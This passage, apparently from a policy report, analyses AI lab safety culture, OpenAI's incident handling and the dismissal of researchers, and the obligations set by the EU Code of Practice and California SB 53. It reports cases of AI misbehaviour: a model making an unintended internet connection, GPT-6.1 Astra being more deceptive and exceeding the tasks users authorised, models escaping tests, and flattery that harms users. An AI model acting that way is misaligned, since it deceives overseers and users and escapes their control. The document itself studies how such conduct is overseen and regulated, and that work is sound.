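Communication failed in a similar way in OpenAI's incident. OpenAI admits that an internal team saw early signs of trouble in late May. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, repaired the faults they knew about and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the May observations were. There is no public evidence that managers refused a request to stop or that anyone was afraid to speak, so the resemblance to Columbia is limited.

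After the incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

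The decision itself can still be slow. On 20 September, monitoring detected a model's unintended internet connection within 15 minutes, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 does not record whether the alert fell under the 30-minute rule.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In another costly decision that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

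OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is better evidence of authority to stop than a written rule. In April 2025, by contrast, the company released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The alignment tests came from threat models in which an AI system deceives people or exceeds its permissions, and this time OpenAI changed a decision because of the results.

But one cancelled release isn't enough to show that OpenAI makes a habit of stopping models. The cancellation came two months after an embarrassing incident, when outsiders were paying close attention. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often staff wanted to stop a model and failed. A month before the cancellation, OpenAI had released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol although it scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests. The company may be more willing to stop a model for misalignment than for harm to vulnerable users. A later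 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as thezvi noted in *AI #195*. An assessor would need results from the same tests for the cancelled model and Astra to judge whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the ongoing computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A manager with a late project might be tempted to cut back the monitoring.

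### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

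In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. They fear that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts.

All three had worked on safeguards that OpenAI depends on. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July incident, and Balesni also took part in that investigation. Korbak had also looked into why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Their departure could therefore weaken safety work, whatever its cause. However, their roles do not prove that OpenAI dismissed them for doing that work.

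A company can have good reasons to punish a breach of confidentiality. Details of a model's weaknesses might help an attacker, and outside evaluators will get less access if companies cannot trust the people who handle the information. Fair treatment, which safety specialists call a just culture, allows punishment but requires a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct that staff know in advance and managers apply to everyone.

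Both accounts could be partly true. A written policy might have forbidden what the researchers did, while many of their colleagues did the same thing every week with their managers' knowledge. For such cases, Reason recommends a substitution test, in which an assessor judges whether a similarly qualified colleague in the same situation would probably have acted the same way. Here, the assessor could compare the researchers' messages to METR with those of other staff and check how OpenAI had handled earlier breaches. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly.

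The public evidence about OpenAI's wider culture is mixed. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that many felt free to express a view on how fast the company should go. The researchers also recall being able to disagree openly. But David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned shortly before the dismissals. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called in *The Atlantic* for AI companies to operate like nuclear plants. One resignation is weak evidence of how thousands of other employees behave when they see a problem.

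### What an outside assessor could measure

An assessor with access to internal records would not have to rely on petitions and resignations to judge a company's safety culture. Safety culture also has some legal weight, since companies should promote a healthy risk culture under the EU's code of practice.

| Part of safety culture | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Share of known problems that staff reported when they saw them | Staff and monitors may overlook the same problems |
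| Fair treatment | How often people who raise concerns leave or miss promotion, compared with similar colleagues | The numbers may be too small |
| Learning | Share of promised repairs finished on time, and how often a fault returns | The company may promise only easy repairs |
| Authority to stop | Time from alert to pause, and how often managers overrule a request to stop | Staff may act faster when they expect scrutiny |

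A count of reports would be a poor measure. Suppose staff saw 50 problems in one quarter and reported 40, then reported only 20 in the next. If they saw 25 problems in that second quarter, they still reported 80% and the company has become safer. If they saw 50, the share fell to 40%, and they may have become afraid to report. An assessor could estimate how many problems staff saw by starting with those that automated monitoring found and checking who had been working on the affected systems.

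The assessor should be more cautious with figures on whether people who raise concerns are treated fairly. If 20 people raise concerns in a year and 10% of all staff normally leave, the assessor should expect two of the 20 to leave. There is about a 13% chance that four or more will leave even if nobody treats them badly. Anonymous surveys and interviews could help explain the departures, if managers never see individual answers.

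OpenAI's disclosure rules already give assessors some figures to check. Any employee can flag suspected model misbehaviour, and can appeal to senior leadership if a manager overrules them. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. The six incidents it disclosed on 16 September included one from the previous October. An assessor could record when an employee first flagged each case, how long publication took and how many cases managers decided to keep private.

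Drills would be a more direct test of the authority to stop. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's first framework, welcomed the framework's plan for "safety drills" to show how well the organisation handled emergencies. An assessor could send a realistic false alert to a junior engineer on a Saturday night, when an important training run is close to its deadline, and time how long it takes to pause the run. Afterwards, the assessor should find out whether the engineer's manager complained about the delay.

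Given the dispute over the dismissals, OpenAI could also tell an assessor how many technical discussions its staff held with METR and other evaluators each month before and after 9 October, and how many requests managers refused. A fall in discussions would not prove that staff were afraid, because a major investigation ended in August and some contact would have stopped anyway. Interviews with staff who stopped contacting evaluators could show which explanation was right.

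## The EU Code of Practice as one legal process for both kinds of analysis

An outside assessor relies on OpenAI's goodwill to learn who can stop a training run there, but a European regulator can now demand an answer. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter combines threat models, capability tests, evidence from use and rules for managers in one process.

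### Who has to comply

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that hundreds of models may exceed the training threshold within a few years.

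Companies choose whether to sign the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code the default way to demonstrate compliance, but companies may use other ways, and signing does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

The legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

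So far the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their models. A month later it asked for more details, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

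A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It does not seem to have done so by early December, or to have fined anyone under these rules. Its capacity is also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the experts who led the Code's drafting had called for 100 in the AI safety unit.

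### One model from the first list to the final report

Suppose the maker of the companion app in the earlier example signs the Code and develops a new general-purpose model. The model can write software and answer questions about biology, and the company plans to use it in the app.

The company first lists risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democracy, discrimination and harm to public mental health. Staff then consider what could contribute to each risk. The factors in the Code include the model's abilities and tendencies, the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the people or places affected. The company adds four risks that the Code names and every signatory must assess, and writes scenarios for each identified risk.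 In one scenario, an amateur makes a dangerous virus with the model's help. In another, the app draws teenagers away from their friends.

Next the company gathers information that does not come from the model. It could interview virologists, search incident databases, and ask teenagers and their teachers how chatbots affect them. The Code suggests all these methods but does not require any particular one, so a company might try to meet the requirement with only web searches and a review of published research.

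Testers then evaluate the model's abilities, tendencies and effects, and what its tools allow it to do. They must include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The company describes how each harm could happen, which the Code calls risk modelling and treats as much the same as threat modelling. The company also estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

The company usually decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with capability tiers it defined in advance. It has to allow a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. For example, it might set a tier at solving 60% of a set of virology tasks. If testers think better tools could add ten percentage points to the model's score, a model that scores 53% should count as having reached the tier.

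The company may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Unlike Google's own rule on misuse, this rule covers development and internal use as well as release. But the company defines "acceptable" itself, and the regulator would have to show that the definition was inadequate.

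By the time of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation and how the company decided to proceed. It includes at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge the results themselves. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

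A change in how people use the model can also require an update. If the company expands the companion app from 1,000 adults to 5 million teenagers, it has to check whether its case for release still holds, even though the model's abilities have not changed.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the company must watch for new evidence about the model, including how it behaves in the company's own products. It must usually give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual circumstances, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

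If the company learns that its model contributed to a serious incident, or suspects so with reasonable likelihood, the Code gives it a deadline for an initial report:

| Outcome | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's files | 5 days |
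| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines suit events with an identifiable victim better than diffuse harm. Suppose that 1,200 of 10,000 teenagers who use the companion app withdraw from their friends, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 who do not use it. The difference is too large to be chance. But if the app caused 200 of the 1,200 cases, the probability that it caused any particular one is only 1 in 6. The company could argue that it has no case to report, even if withdrawal counts as serious harm to health. Its monitoring might reveal the pattern, but none of the deadlines would clearly apply.

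Even large incidents have raised doubts about the duty to report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) thinks the law may not have required the serious incident report that OpenAI sent to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. The Code refers to incidents throughout a model's life, including development, so signatories have less room to argue that such escapes are not covered.

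In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Who is responsible inside the company

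Carlucci and colleagues found several safety tasks with no named owner in companies' public documents. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | An arrangement the Code accepts |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
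| Checking that the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation in the third row resembles the independent technical authority that investigators recommended after the loss of Columbia, but the Code does not give the risk officer a veto over a release. The company must tell the AI Office how it reached its decision, so officials could at least learn whether the risk officer objected.

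Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Suggested signs of this include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has good reason to believe. This protection would not clearly cover an employee who spoke to an outside evaluator such as METR, because METR is not a public authority.

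### Four named risks and a wider search

The four named risks are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. All but the last are familiar subjects of threat modelling. The search for other risks leaves more room for system-level analysis, but the Code treats what it finds differently:

| | Named risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to assess it? | Always | Only if it meets the legal definition of a systemic risk |
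| How does the company decide whether it is acceptable? | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The same kind of tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

The flexibility in the second row is sensible, because no test of the model alone could show how many teenagers will lose touch with their friends. The legal definition in the first row is a bigger obstacle. A company could argue that older and weaker chatbots also isolate people, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and needs no further assessment. Officials might reply that a more capable model remembers more, sounds more human and keeps teenagers talking for longer. They would need a comparison of the older and newer models with real users to support this, but the company could avoid running one if it had already ruled the risk out.

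### How the drafts changed the balance

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source, as Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes. The types included large-scale discrimination as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to assess only the four risks now named, and moved threats to fundamental rights, public health and society to a list for "potential consideration". The draft presented its changes mainly as simplification and clarification. Civil society groups objected that this made protection against discrimination and other present harms optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that a voluntary code was narrowing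 a law they had passed.

Industry groups pressed for fewer duties, arguing that parts of the drafts, such as compulsory outside testing, went beyond the Act. When the final version appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and exceeded the scope of the Act.

The final text gave civil society part of what it wanted. Companies must search for the wider risks, but they can drop any that do not meet the legal definition. They have a reasonable case for some limit, since a model's developer cannot predict every product that others will build with it, and other EU laws already deal with discrimination and privacy. That case is less persuasive when the developer also makes the product, as with the companion app, because it can study the users directly.

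### What signatories have done

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the Code. Since it appeared, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all added harmful manipulation to the risks in their published frameworks, which suggests that the Code has influenced which risks they list.

Some of these additions contain little detail. The Code requires measurable tiers and an estimate of probability and severity for every named risk. OpenAI published neither for manipulation, and Microsoft set no thresholds for manipulation or loss of control. The public frameworks appear to fall short of the Code on these points, although the companies may have given the AI Office more information.

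The wider search does not appear to have added a fifth risk to any of these frameworks. Anthropic explicitly leaves social effects out of its policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, shows how a company could go further. It always selects the four named risks and then adds others according to their scale, speed and similar characteristics. Companies using it must also write tiers for every risk they select. A model reaches the template's sample tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An equally precise tier for teenage loneliness would be harder to write.

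There also seems to be no published case of the wider search delaying or changing a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited alignment tests, which concern loss of control. A confidential Model Report could contain such a case, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company studied public mental health carefully or dismissed it in a sentence.

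Even the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. According to Uuk, an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complains about this and urges the EU to develop the means to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results. One useful check would be to ask each signatory of the Code for its original list of possible risks and its reasons for dropping any of them. If all of them had dropped mental health because weaker models also affect it, officials could decide whether they accept that reading of the law.

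### An undefined standard for risk modelling

The Code requires "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't specify which methods qualify. Its glossary describes the state of the art only as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what the companies themselves accept as best. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

The Code accepts estimates in very different forms. One company could simulate thousands of possible attacks, as SaferAI does, while another writes "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The second estimate has all the faults of a risk matrix, but an official who wanted to reject it would have no agreed method to cite. If the Code had required numerical estimates for every risk, however, companies might have had to invent figures for loss of control. The AI Office could instead require each company to state its assumptions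 and what evidence would change its estimate.

### California's narrower definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds the companies it covers but addresses a narrower set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a model contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

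*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Like the Code, SB 53 leaves risk assessment methods largely to the companies. Its numerical limits are easier to apply than the EU's "significant impact" wording, and they keep a small regulator focused on catastrophes.

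But the words "single incident" exclude most diffuse harm. In the hypothetical GPT-4o example, flattery led to 5,000 serious injuries a week, each from a separate conversation. These injuries would not meet California's definition, however long they continued. The EU's definition has no such limit and expressly includes public health, so the AI Office could treat them as a systemic risk. It would first have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, which could be difficult because much weaker chatbots can also flatter people.
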